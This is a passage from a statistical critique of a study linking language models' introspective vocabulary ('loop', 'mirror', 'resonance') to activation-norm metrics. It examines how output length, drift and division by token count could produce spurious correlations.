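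Take a series of norms that runs 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is a perfect loop, and its lag-1 autocorrelation is about −0.5. The same is true of any series that repeats every three tokens, whatever three values it contains (as long as they are not all equal). For a smooth wave that repeats every $p$ tokens, the formula is

$$\rho_1 = \cos(2\pi / p),$$

which gives −1 for a loop of two tokens, 0 for four, 0.81 for ten and 0.998 for a hundred. All four series are equally repetitive.

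Dadfar interprets the correlation differently, claiming that activation vectors at successive tokens are more self-similar in runs with many "loop" words, and that the model produces these words when its activations show repetitive patterns. Norms can't establish the first claim, because activations with similar norms may point in very different directions. In the second, Dadfar confuses similarity between neighbouring activations with a return to an earlier state.

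The format of the output could also affect this metric. Each item in a numbered list starts with a number and some punctuation, and these tokens may well have different norms from the words that follow. If the norm rose and fell smoothly once per item, the lag-1 autocorrelation would be 0.81 for ten-token items and 0.95 for twenty-token items. A run with longer observations would then score higher without being more repetitive. Real norms are much more irregular, but the example shows that sentence length could move the metric in the direction that Dadfar attributes to looping.

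Autocorrelation at longer lags would measure looping better than lag-1 autocorrelation does. The series 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 scores 1 at lag 3, and a run that kept returning to the same pattern would show a peak at the length of that pattern. Researchers could also compare the full activation vectors at distant tokens and count how often the model returns to nearly the same one. Dadfar's published scripts can record activations token by token, so others could try both measures. If "loop" correlated more strongly with these measures than with lag-1 autocorrelation, the case that the word has its ordinary meaning would be considerably stronger.

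"Surge" is closer to its metric, the largest norm, because a surge involves a high level of something. But the word also implies a sudden rise, which the metric doesn't measure. The series 2, 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 contains a surge and the series 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 climbs gradually, but both have a largest value of 3.

A single odd token can also set the maximum for reasons unrelated to content. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that in two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, the norm at the first position is about 14 times the typical norm later in the text. That first token is a fixed marker that the software adds automatically, and its norm was identical across eight different prompts. If Dadfar's series had included such a token, every run would have had the same largest norm, and no word could have correlated with it. This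 evidently didn't happen, because the average largest norm differed between topics when Llama wrote about outside events (3.04 for texts about electrical surges and 2.59 for texts about crowds). Either the recording left out the start of the prompt or the spike doesn't exist at layer 5 of the larger Llama model. Interpreting a link between a word and a maximum still requires checking which token set the maximum.

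In Qwen, the same metric is paired with "resonance". In physics, resonance is the strong response of a system to repeated pushes at its natural frequency. It involves both a large amplitude and a frequency, but the largest norm has no frequency. The other words in the family fit even less well. An echo, for example, is a weaker copy of a sound that arrives after a delay. In a series of norms, it would appear as autocorrelation at the length of the delay and need not raise the maximum. Dadfar did test "resonance" against power at middle frequencies, which is arguably closer to its meaning, but that correlation disappeared after division by token count.

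The strongest pair in the study is also the hardest to interpret. A mirror produces a reversed copy, so the natural counterpart in a series would be symmetry, in which the second half repeats the first in reverse. Symmetry depends on where each wave's peaks fall, but spectral power measures only how strong each wave is, so it can't detect symmetry. For example, the series 1, 2, 2, 1 is symmetric and the series 1, 1, 2, 2 is not, but they have the same power at every frequency.

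Qwen may use "mirror" in the sense of self-reflection, to mean that it is observing its own processing. This reading fits the text more naturally, and "reflect" belongs to the same family of words. But there is no obvious reason why a model that observed itself more would have a norm that drifted more slowly. That link would need its own argument before the pairing could count as evidence that "mirror" has its ordinary meaning.

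"Expand" does have some connection to slow variation. If something in the model grew steadily over a run, and the norm grew with it, most of the resulting power would be at low frequencies. But the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 have identical power at every frequency, so a model whose norm shrank over the run would score just as high as one whose norm grew. One could test the word's meaning by fitting a straight line to the norms of each run and checking whether "expand" goes with an upward slope.

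Low-frequency power is also paired with both "mirror" and "expand", although the words mean quite different things. Qwen may use them interchangeably, or both counts may depend on something broader that also affects the metric. In either case, the correlation does not show that one run was more mirror-like and another more expansive.

Even "shimmer", which sounds apt, only partly matches variability in the norm. The series 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 flickers and 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 changes only once, but they have the same standard deviation.

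### The reply that the words have private senses

A defender of the study could answer that this criticism wrongly assumes the models use words in their ordinary sense. Humans have no word for the slow variation of an activation norm, so a model that had some access to that quantity would have to borrow one, and it might use "mirror". Physicists similarly call a property of quarks "colour", though it is unrelated to visible colour.

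Some evidence suggests that a word can work differently for a model than for a human reader. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google model, and trained only the new word's vector. The training examples paired a request for an answer described by the new word with a one-sentence reply, so the word came to mean something like "very short". When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack".

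"Lack" doesn't mean brevity to a human reader, but when the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never encountered the trained word, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

The experiment makes the defender's reply more plausible, but it also shows that a model's choice of a word is weak evidence of a private sense until someone tests the word. Hewitt and colleagues tested Gemma's synonym "lack" by substituting it for the trained word and measuring the effect, a procedure they call plug-in evaluation. Many synonyms did badly. Across seven concepts, the trained words produced on average 92% of the intended change in behaviour, while the first synonym that Gemma suggested produced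 25% and the best one 39%. For a word trained to make the model use "like" more often, even the best synonym produced only 5%.

The direction of the test also differs. Hewitt and colleagues put a word into the prompt and observed its effect on the output, whereas in a readout an internal quantity has to affect which words come out. The closest equivalent for Dadfar's study would be to write a dictionary in advance, defining "mirror" as high low-frequency power in the norm at layer 8, and then test whether use of the word predicts that power in new runs. Ideally, those runs would answer a question other than "What are you?", since a definition that held for only one prompt would hardly count as a private sense of the word. The runs would also need to vary in their use of "mirror" without varying in length.

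Accepting the reply would undo part of the study's own reasoning. Dadfar justifies the choice of pairs by what the words mean. If the words have private senses, their ordinary meaning gives no reason to pair "loop" with autocorrelation instead of any other metric. The right pairs would have to be identified from the data, among the 30 possible combinations of Llama's five word families and six metrics. The argument from shared vocabulary would also be weaker, because Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all write "resonance" but the word could have a different sense in each model.

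A reader can no longer learn anything from the text alone. To understand 71 mentions of mirrors, they would need a dictionary that only people who had already recorded the model's activations could write.

Dadfar's wording became more cautious on this point. In the abstract of 9 February 2026, Dadfar wrote that self-reports can, under appropriate conditions, "provide veridical information about internal computational states". The version submitted the next day uses "reliably track" instead. Veridical means true, and the private-sense reply doesn't guarantee that a self-report is true as an ordinary reader would understand it. Tracking requires only that the word and the quantity vary together.

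Each model would also need its own dictionary. Llama and Qwen both write "loop" and "resonance" when they describe themselves, but Dadfar reports that the statistically significant pairs are specific to each architecture. "Loop" is paired with autocorrelation in Llama, while Qwen's strongest pairs involve other words and, in two cases, another metric. Dadfar takes this as a sign that each model develops its own vocabulary for its own dynamics. We would also see this difference if the significant pairs depended on which words each model happened to use most in its longer or more repetitive runs. "Lack", by contrast, kept its unusual effect when the researchers moved it from Gemma to Gemini, although both models come from Google and probably share some training data.

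## How output length makes unrelated measures correlate

Output length alone could produce correlations as strong as those Dadfar found. The strength of such correlations depends on how often the word appears, how much the runs differ in length, and how closely the activation metric correlates with length.

### From length to word counts

Suppose a model writes "mirror" at random, with the same small probability $\lambda$ at every token, regardless of its activations. In a run of $N$ tokens, the count $W$ of "mirror" then has a mean of $\lambda N$ and a variance of about $\lambda N$.

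Now let the runs differ in length, with an average of $\mu$ tokens and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The ratio $v = \sigma / \mu$ is the coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread as a fraction of the average. If the average count is $m = \lambda \mu$, the variance of the count across runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = m + m^2 v^2.$$

Chance contributes the first term and length the second. The covariance of count and length is $\lambda \sigma^2$, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives their correlation:

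$$r(W, N) = \frac{\lambda \sigma^2}{\sigma \sqrt{m + m^2 v^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{m v^2}{1 + m v^2}}.$$

The count of a rare word correlates only weakly with output length, because chance has a large effect on small counts. As a word gets more common, the correlation approaches 1.

The next step is from length to the activation metric $A$. If the word has no connection to the metric except through length, the two correlations multiply:

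$$r(W, A) = r(W, N) \times r(N, A).$$

If output lengths were spread evenly between 3,000 and 30,000 tokens, the range that Dadfar's prompt produces, $v$ would be 0.47, so 0.5 is a reasonable value to assume in these formulas. The runs may cluster more tightly, so the table also includes 0.2. Its three middle columns are calculated from Dadfar's average counts and do not appear in the study.

| Word family | Average count | r with length if v = 0.2 | r with length if v = 0.5 | r with a metric that correlates 0.7 with length (v = 0.5) | Dadfar's raw r |
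|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loop (Llama) | 4.4 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| expand (Qwen) | 14 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| resonance (Qwen) | 33 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| mirror (Qwen) | 71 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

With a $v$ of 0.5, a meaningless word as common as each of these would have a higher correlation than Dadfar measured for the real word. This assumes that the metrics correlate with length at 0.7. Reproducing Dadfar's figures exactly would require correlations with length between 0.57 and 0.66, which would have to be checked for each metric.

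The formula could also explain why the raw correlations are larger in Qwen. Qwen's three word families are all more common than "loop" is in Llama, so length would have a stronger effect on their counts, even if neither model's words described anything.

### Uneven word use

Real text doesn't scatter words at a fixed rate. Some runs may favour "mirror" for reasons unrelated to their length. If the rate itself has a coefficient of variation $u$ across runs, the formula becomes

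$$r(W, N) = \frac{v}{\sqrt{1/m + u^2 + v^2 + u^2 v^2}}.$$

When $u$ and $v$ are both 0.5, the correlation with length falls from 0.97 to 0.66 for "mirror" and from 0.72 to 0.56 for "loop". For common words, this drop is much larger than the one caused by chance.

Occurrences of a word also cluster together. In one Llama run with 11 "loop" words, the model coined the name "Self-Reference Loop" and later referred back to it. If every occurrence of a word came with two more, the 1 in the denominator of the original formula would become a 3. The correlation would drop to 0.52 for "loop" but only to 0.92 for "mirror".

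A late start has the opposite effect. The words "loop" and "mirror" tend to come after the stock sentences about being an AI assistant. Suppose that runs average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and that "loop" never appears in the first 2,000 tokens. The part where it can appear then averages 4,000 tokens with the same standard deviation, so $v$ is 0.75 instead of 0.5. The correlation between "loop" and length rises from 0.72 to 0.84.

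Repetition also grows with length faster than independent draws would suggest. According to research summarised in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), the longest repeated stretch in a random sequence grows with the logarithm of its length, and in natural language it grows faster than that. Model output can even collapse into a loop. In *LoopGuard* (2026), a paper on preventing such collapses, the diversity of long outputs stayed high at first, then dropped sharply and remained low. Smaller models failed earlier and more often than larger ones.

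The assumption that only length connects the word and the metric fails when a run collapses into repetition. If the repeated passage contains "loop", the word's count and the autocorrelation may rise together, and their correlation can exceed the product of their correlations with length. If the passage doesn't contain the word, the count stops growing and the correlation weakens. With only 50 runs, a few collapsed ones could change the result in either direction.

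### How each metric responds to length

All of Dadfar's metrics summarise norms, and norms seem to carry little information about concepts. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models, including the larger Llama model that Dadfar used. Probes given only an activation's direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only the norm did little better than chance. The study didn't test concepts like "loop" or "mirror", but its results are a reason to look for mundane influences on the norm before semantic ones.

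Low-frequency spectral power depends on length most obviously, because it adds up over the run.

The largest norm grows more slowly. Each extra token could exceed the current maximum, but this becomes less likely as a run goes on. If the norms were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest of 3,000 would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 30,000 about 4.1. The maximum would also vary by roughly 0.3 standard deviations between runs of the same length. For lengths spread evenly over that range, the correlation between length and the largest norm would be about 0.4. Real norms are neither independent nor normally distributed. Frequent extreme values would make the maximum grow faster, but if a single unusual token set the maximum in every run, the effect would disappear.

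At 0.4, length would give "resonance" a correlation of just under 0.4 with the largest norm. Length could therefore account for the part of Dadfar's correlation, about 0.3, that doesn't depend on a few extreme runs.

The standard deviation of the norm has no such built-in growth. If the norm fluctuates around a constant level, a long run and a short one have about the same standard deviation. It grows if the level drifts. Take a norm that fluctuates independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, and whose level also rises by 1 every 5,000 tokens. Over a run in which the level rises by $D$ in total, the standard deviation is

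$$s = \sqrt{1 + D^2/12},$$

which is 1.04 for a run of 5,000 tokens and 1.53 for one of 20,000.

Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much norms varied relative to their average, first at each position in the text and then across more and more pooled positions. In most of the instruction-tuned models, this relative variation was lower for generated tokens than for prompt tokens, and the pooled figure soon levelled off, whereas a steady drift in norms would have kept raising it. But the paper's generation-based evaluations used continuations of 128 tokens, which are too short to reveal a drift of the size in the example. The stability they found is therefore mild evidence against drift in Dadfar's runs, which are many times longer.

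Lag-1 autocorrelation has a well-known dependence on length, which turns out to be negligible here. Short series underestimate it, because the average from which we measure the fluctuations comes from the same few values. Kendall, and Marriott and Pope, published formulas for this bias in 1954. For a series in which each value depends on the previous one with strength $\phi$, plus noise, Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, give the approximation

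$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{1 + 3\phi}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of values. In their simulations, the average bias over a wide range of $\phi$ was −0.080 for series of 15 values and −0.037 for series of 30. At 3,000 tokens and a $\phi$ of 0.5, the formula gives −0.0008. Chance alone moves the estimate by about 0.016 at that length, twenty times as much, so nobody could detect the bias in 50 runs.

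The bias can shrink much more slowly in series with long memory, where even distant values remain correlated. According to *Bias Correction of Persistence Measures in Fractionally Integrated Models* (2013), autocorrelations estimated from such series can substantially understate their persistence. For example, fractional Gaussian noise with a Hurst exponent of 0.9 is strongly persistent, with a true lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.74. A rough calculation gives an average estimate of about 0.68 at 3,000 tokens and 0.70 at 30,000. Even in this rather extreme case, a tenfold difference in length changes the estimate by only 0.02 or 0.03.

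Drift has a far larger effect. A slowly rising level makes neighbouring norms similar, and the longer it rises, the more it outweighs the random fluctuations. In the drifting series above, the lag-1 autocorrelation is

$$\rho_1 \approx \frac{D^2/12}{1 + D^2/12},$$

which is 0.08 at 5,000 tokens and 0.57 at 20,000. The fluctuations themselves are completely independent in both runs. So the classical bias gives no reason to worry about "loop" and autocorrelation, but drift would, and so would a collapse into repetition late in a long run.

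### The control-word test

Dadfar used ten common words to test whether output length affected the metrics: "the", "and", "processing", "system", "question", "pull", "word", "that", "what" and "observe". If length drives a metric, these words should correlate with that metric too. Dadfar tested each word against five metrics in the 50 unsteered Llama runs. Of the 50 word-metric pairs, 16 had a p-value below 0.05, compared with the 2.5 expected by chance.

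According to Dadfar, the significant results cluster on spectral power, where "the" reached 0.65. The count of "the" is almost a measure of length. If the word makes up 3% of a run of 5,000 tokens, it appears 150 times, and the formula gives a correlation with length of 0.99. So 0.65 is a fair estimate of the correlation between spectral power and length in Llama. If the same figure holds in Qwen, and $v$ is 0.5, length alone would produce a correlation with low-frequency power of 0.63 for "mirror" and 0.57 for "expand". Dadfar measured 0.62 and 0.58. The close match is partly luck, since both assumptions could be wrong, but it means the raw spectral correlations are no evidence that either word is a readout. Dadfar accepts that raw spectral power is sensitive to length and relies on spectral power divided by token count.

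The control words correlated more weakly with the other two metrics. None exceeded 0.30 on the largest norm. On lag-1 autocorrelation, "loop" reached 0.44, while the control word "pull" reached 0.40 and the other nine stayed below 0.32. Dadfar concludes that these two metrics respond to the model's processing rather than to length.

The test counts against the simplest length explanation for "loop". If length were the only cause, "the" should correlate with autocorrelation more strongly than "loop" does, because its count follows length more closely. But the correlation for "the" was below 0.32. If length could contribute at most 0.32, a word as rare as "loop" would reach only 0.72 × 0.32 = 0.23, about half the correlation Dadfar found.

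The margin is uncertain because, with 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for "loop" extends down to 0.18, so it includes 0.23. The gap between "loop" and the control words is also small. The correlation for "loop" is only 0.04 higher than for "pull". If the counts of two words correlate at 0.5 with each other, their correlations with a third quantity must differ by about 0.26 to be statistically significant.

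Dadfar discounts "pull" because it comes from the methodology and tracks the output's dynamics "by design". A model that labels its observations "Pull 1" and "Pull 2" writes the word once per item, so the count reflects the number of items and how the model formats them. That explains why "pull" might correlate with autocorrelation, but it doesn't strengthen the case for "loop". It suggests that the layout of the list affects autocorrelation, so a run laid out as named steps, with headings such as "Recursive Loop", could have both a high "loop" count and high autocorrelation for the same reason.

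The 16 significant results are also hard to reconcile with a clean division between the metrics. There are only ten control words, so spectral power can account for at most ten of the results, and at least six must come from the other four metrics, where chance would produce two. This excess is weaker evidence than it seems, because the counts of common words rise and fall together, so a coincidence that affects one is likely to affect several. Still, some of these metrics may depend on length or format more than individual correlations of around 0.3 suggest.

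The control-word test gives its strongest evidence against a length confound for the largest norm in Llama. This does little to support self-report, though, because "surge" correlated with that metric just as strongly when Llama wrote about ocean waves. For Qwen, Dadfar reports control-word results only for spectral power divided by token count, so the link between "resonance" and the largest norm has no equivalent check. Dadfar also gives no control-word result for the standard deviation, the metric paired with "shimmer".

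Common words are also an imperfect match for "loop", which is rare and comes in bursts. Better controls would include words that appear about four times per run and cluster in a similar way, but have no connection to self-description. If many of those words had correlations of at least 0.44 with autocorrelation, the result for "loop" would be unremarkable, but if almost none did, the case for a real connection would be much stronger.

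### Length bias in measures of uncertainty

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that output length produced misleading agreement between two measures of language models. Their paper, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about an answer. A good method should give wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. The standard score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

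One simple method multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. Every factor is below 1, so the product falls as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12.

Many evaluations judge whether an answer is right by measuring how much it overlaps with a short reference answer. One common overlap measure penalises extra words, so a correct but wordy answer can count as wrong. If the answer's length also makes the model look uncertain, the uncertainty measure appears to have predicted an error even though the answer was right.

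Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of deciding whether an answer was right. The ranking of the methods depended on how answers were marked. They also included answer length as if it were an uncertainty method. Length did about as well as real methods when answers were marked by their overlap with the reference answer, but it came last when another language model judged them. Human annotators agreed with the language-model judges more than with most of the overlap measures, so length's good performance was an artefact of the marking.

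The paper also proves that random marking errors, unrelated to the uncertainty scores, make the evaluation noisier without favouring any method. Errors that share a cause with the scores bias the evaluation, and collecting more answers doesn't remove the bias. The same is true of word counts and activation metrics. A thousand more of Dadfar's runs would make the correlation between "mirror" and raw spectral power more precise, but they wouldn't reduce the contribution from length.

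Santilli and colleagues could compare the marking with human judgements of which answers were right, but nobody has equivalent judgements of what "loop" should mean inside Llama. Their use of length as a competing explanation is still easy to apply here. The number of tokens in each run can be added to the ten control words, and its correlation with autocorrelation would replace the indirect estimate from "the". Dadfar's public archive includes the data from the 50 unsteered Llama runs, so this comparison needs no new experiment.

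## What dividing by token count removes and what it leaves

Dadfar corrects spectral power for output length by dividing each run's total by its number of tokens. This removes the effect of length only if the total grows in proportion to length. If the total grows as $N^a$, where $N$ is the number of tokens, the result scales as $N^{a-1}$. When $a$ is 2, the result still doubles when the length doubles, and when $a$ is below 1, it shrinks as runs get longer.

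The type-token ratio, a common measure of lexical diversity, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Longer texts contain more different words, but they also repeat more of them, so the ratio falls. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), which compares the writing of 13 language models, found that vocabulary size rose and the ratio fell as answers got longer. Rankings of the models by either measure largely reflected how much they wrote.

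### How low-frequency power grows

Low-frequency power is the sum of $P_k$ over the slowest waves, where $P_k$ is the squared size of the Fourier sum for the wave with $k$ cycles per run. How it grows with $N$ depends on how the norms behave and on which waves count as slow.

Take norms that fluctuate independently around a constant average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. This is white noise. Each token's fluctuation then adds a step of random size and direction to the Fourier sum, as in a random walk. Most of the steps cancel, and the average squared distance after $N$ steps is $N\sigma^2$, which is therefore the average power of each wave. The slowest $K$ waves together have an average power of

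$$P_{\text{low}} = K N \sigma^2.$$

Dividing by $N$ leaves $K\sigma^2$, so the correction works exactly.

Dividing by token count fails if the low band is a fixed share of the waves instead of a fixed number. A run of $N$ tokens has about $N/2$ distinct waves, so the slowest 10% are 100 waves at 2,000 tokens and 400 waves at 8,000. Each wave also has four times as much power in the longer run. The total power in the band is therefore 16 times as high, and dividing by $N$ still leaves it four times as high.

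The average norm causes a similar problem if the analysis doesn't subtract it before the transform and the low band includes $k = 0$. The power at $k = 0$ is the square of the sum of the norms, or $N^2 \bar n^2$, where $\bar n$ is their average. For a run of 2,000 tokens with an average norm of 2 and fluctuations of 0.3, it would be 16 million, compared with about 180 for each of the other waves. After division by $N$, the metric would be roughly proportional to output length.

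Drift also makes power grow faster than length. If the norm rises steadily by $D$ in total over a run, the contributions from different tokens no longer cancel like the steps of a random walk, and the power of the slow waves is

$$P_k \approx \frac{D^2 N^2}{4\pi^2 k^2}.$$

Even a small drift can add more power to the slowest wave than white noise does. The drift $D$ only has to exceed $2\pi\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.14 standard deviations at 2,000 tokens and 0.07 at 8,000. A trend that small would not be visible in a plot of the norms, and Aparin and Gaintseva's evidence that norms are fairly stable doesn't rule it out.

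Dadfar's protocol gives a reason to expect drift. Over the course of 1,000 observations, the output changes from wordy early entries to sparse ones about the process itself, which Dadfar calls content thinning. If the norm differs between these styles and every run makes the same transition, the total drift will be about the same in short and long runs. A norm that rose at a constant rate per token would be worse, because $D$ itself would then grow with $N$.

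Finally, the norms may have stronger slow fluctuations than fast ones, without any steady trend. A common model for this is noise whose power falls with frequency $f$ as $1/f^\beta$. A longer run has room for slower waves, and these are stronger, so

$$P_k \propto N \left(\frac{N}{k}\right)^{\beta}.$$

For a fixed number of waves, the total grows as $N^{1+\beta}$, and dividing by $N$ leaves $N^\beta$.

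The table compares a run of 8,000 tokens with one of 2,000. In every row except the second, the low band is a fixed number of waves.

| What the norms do | Total grows as | Increase in total | Increase after dividing by token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | $N$ | 4 times | none |
| White noise, with a fixed share of the waves | $N^2$ | 16 times | 4 times |
| Constant average, not subtracted | $N^2$ | 16 times | 4 times |
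| Drift of the same total size in each run | $N^2$ | 16 times | 4 times |
| Drift at the same rate per token | $N^4$ | 256 times | 64 times |
| $1/f^\beta$ noise with $\beta = 0.5$ | $N^{1.5}$ | 8 times | 2 times |
| $1/f^\beta$ noise with $\beta = 1$ | $N^2$ | 16 times | 4 times |

Dadfar defines the metric as total power "in the lowest frequency bands". The paper doesn't state how many waves these bands contain or whether the analysis subtracts the average norm first, so its definition could match more than one row. The released data allow a check that doesn't depend on knowing the definition. Across the 50 runs, one can fit

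$$\log P_{\text{low}} = c + a \log N$$

and see whether the slope $a$ is close to 1.

Even in the white-noise case, using a fixed number of waves makes the metric measure different rhythms in runs of different lengths. The wave with three cycles takes about 670 tokens per cycle in a run of 2,000 tokens and about 2,700 in a run of 8,000. A better method would cut every run into windows of 2,000 tokens, compute the low-frequency power of each window, and average the results. All runs would then have the same waves and the same $N$. Subtracting a straight line from the norms would also remove any steady drift, although a steady rise is arguably what "expand" ought to track.

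### The correlations after division

The correction had very different effects on the four pairs for which Dadfar reports it:

| Word family | Metric | Before division | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror (Qwen) | low-frequency power | r = 0.62 | r = 0.60 |
| expand (Qwen) | low-frequency power | r = 0.58 | r = 0.59 |
| resonance (Qwen) | mid-frequency power | r = 0.45 | r = −0.04 |
| pulse (Llama) | low-frequency power | r = 0.29, p = 0.038 | p = 0.052 |

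Dadfar concludes that length entirely explained the correlation between "resonance" and mid-frequency power, and reports it as a null result. The drop in correlation after dividing by token count also suggests that the division left no factor of $N$ in that band. If it had, a word that appears 33 times per run would probably have stayed clearly correlated with the metric. The middle band is therefore unlikely to be defined as a fixed share of the waves, added up and then divided by $N$.

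This doesn't settle whether division worked at low frequencies. An average norm left unsubtracted would appear only at $k = 0$. A steady drift would put about 61% of its power in the slowest wave and less than 6% in all waves beyond the tenth combined. Either could distort the low band, which contains the results that survived, while leaving the middle band clean.

The change in significance for "pulse" is not very informative. With 50 runs, a p-value of 0.052 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so the correction barely changed the estimate. "Pulse" words also appear in only a minority of runs, and Dadfar already treated the pair as preliminary because it failed a rank correlation test.

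For "expand", the correlation of 0.58 before division depended heavily on a few extreme runs, and the correlation of 0.59 after division may too. Dadfar gives only a Pearson correlation for power per token, which isn't enough to tell. If the same runs are still extreme after division, the second correlation is no more reliable than the first.

The correction doesn't apply to the correlation of 0.54 between "resonance" and the largest norm. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) warns that longer contexts could affect the maximum because it is an extreme statistic. In its tests, repeated subsamples gave peaks of the same order of magnitude. That result is too coarse to rule out an effect of length here, because much smaller differences can produce a correlation across runs. In Llama's texts about outside events, for instance, the average largest norm was only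 17% higher for electrical surges than for crowds.

Dividing the largest norm by token count would worsen the confounding by length. Suppose the largest norm is 3.0 in a run of 3,000 tokens and 3.2 in a run of 30,000. Per 1,000 tokens, the values are 1.0 and 0.11, so the divided metric mostly measures how short the run is, and the count of almost any word would correlate negatively with it. Averaging the largest norms from windows of equal length would avoid this.

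### What the control words show

After division by token count, none of the ten control words in Qwen had a correlation with spectral power above 0.13. In Llama, "the" had a correlation of 0.65 with raw spectral power. This is the strongest reply to the length objection, because common words like "the" should have correlated more strongly with Qwen's metric if division had left a large length factor in it.

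A leftover factor of $N$ would usually produce a noticeable correlation with length. If the coefficient of variation of output length is 0.5, a metric equal to $N$ times some unrelated quantity could correlate with length as weakly as 0.13 only if that quantity's standard deviation were more than three times its average. A few extreme runs could produce such a spread, but ordinary variation would not. Most of the troublesome rows in the table are therefore unlikely for Qwen, provided that its runs varied in length. They probably did, since length explained the "resonance" correlation and 14 of the 50 runs were too short for another metric, which requires more than 5,120 tokens.

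The bound also conflicts with the idea that the "mirror" count is little more than a measure of length. Three correlations computed from the same runs constrain one another. If a metric correlates at $r_1$ with one word and at $r_2$ with another, the two words can correlate with each other by at most

$$r_1 r_2 + \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}.$$

Given the metric's correlations of 0.60 with the count of "mirror" words and 0.13 with the count of "the", the two counts can correlate with each other at no more than 0.87. This calculation uses Dadfar's figures but doesn't appear in the study. If Qwen used "mirror" words at the same rate in every run, their count would correlate at about 0.97 with length, given how much lengths vary, and nearly as strongly with the count of "the". That would exceed the limit, so some runs must use "mirror" words at a higher rate than others, and that difference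 must be related to the metric.

Length alone can't explain the result for "mirror" after dividing by token count. If the word's count followed length almost perfectly, and length correlated with the metric at 0.13, the count would correlate with the metric at only about 0.13, but the observed correlation is 0.60.

This reply is incomplete because Dadfar reports only the upper bound of 0.13, without the ten correlations, their values before division, or a direct correlation with token count. "Below 0.13" could include large negative values, which would mean division had overcorrected. That would hardly help the length objection, because an overcorrected metric would tend to lower the correlation for "mirror". Extreme runs are a more serious concern, because they can weaken a Pearson correlation with length even if most runs follow it closely. A rank correlation between token count and power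 per token would address this.

The control words are also a poor test for repetition. A run that collapses into repeating a short phrase about mirrors would have a high count of "mirror" but not necessarily of "the". If such runs also had unusually strong slow variation for their length, "mirror" would correlate with power per token and "the" would not, as in Qwen, even if "mirror" did not describe the activations.

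### A corrected metric and an uncorrected count

After the correction, Dadfar compares a metric per token with a total word count. If power per token is independent of length, this mismatch weakens any correlation rather than producing one, because differences in length change the count without changing the metric.

To see by how much, let $\rho$ be the correlation between power per token, $q$, and the rate at which the model uses the word. Let $m$ be the average count, $u$ the coefficient of variation of the rate, and $v$ that of length. If length is independent of the other two, the correlation between the total count $W$ and the metric is

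$$r(W, q) = \rho \, \frac{u}{\sqrt{1/m + u^2 + v^2 + u^2 v^2}}.$$

For "mirror", with an average count of 71 and $u$ and $v$ both equal to 0.5, the fraction is 0.66. A correlation of 0.60 with the total count would then require a correlation of 0.91 with the rate. If $v$ is 0.2 instead, the required correlation falls to 0.67.

If Qwen's use of "mirror" words tracks slow variation in the norm, and division has removed the effect of length, the number of "mirror" words per 1,000 tokens should correlate with the metric more strongly than the total does. A correlation well below 0.60 would mean that much of the published correlation came from the part of the count that depends on length. Dadfar measures the density of introspective vocabulary in the steering experiments but doesn't report how the density of "mirror" words correlates with power per token.

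A correlation of 0.91 would be remarkably strong for a word family that mixes several senses of "reflect". Either the runs differ less in length than the protocol's wide range suggests, or the rate of "mirror" words varies more than this example assumes, or length still affects the metric.

### How ratios create correlations

Two rates with the same divisor can correlate even when the quantities being divided are unrelated. The statistician Karl Pearson showed this in 1897 and called it spurious correlation. If the two quantities and the divisor are all independent and vary by the same small percentage, the rates have a correlation of about 0.5. If the divisor varies much more than the other two, the correlation approaches 1.

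In the five invented runs below, the word count and the metric have no correlation with each other or with output length.

| Output length (tokens) | Count of "mirror" | Metric | "Mirror" per 1,000 tokens | Metric per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 44 | 95 | 22.0 | 47.5 |
| 4,000 | 38 | 110 | 9.5 | 27.5 |
| 6,000 | 36 | 100 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| 8,000 | 38 | 90 | 4.8 | 11.3 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 105 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

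The correlation between the last two columns is 0.98. Both columns fall because they are divided by the same growing token count. In the opening section's table, the totals correlated because of length, and the rates didn't correlate. Dividing was the right correction for that table because uses of the word and the metric both grew in proportion to length. Neither grows with length here, so dividing introduces a correlation caused by length.

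Actual word counts probably fall between these examples. A model might use most of its "mirror" words early in a run and then move on to other images, so that its rate over the whole run falls with length. If it starts using them late, the rate rises with length. For example, if a model writes no "mirror" words in its first 2,000 tokens and then 10 per 1,000 tokens, a run of 4,000 tokens contains 20 (5 per 1,000) and a run of 10,000 contains 80 (8 per 1,000). Any metric that still rises with length after division by token count would correlate with that rate.

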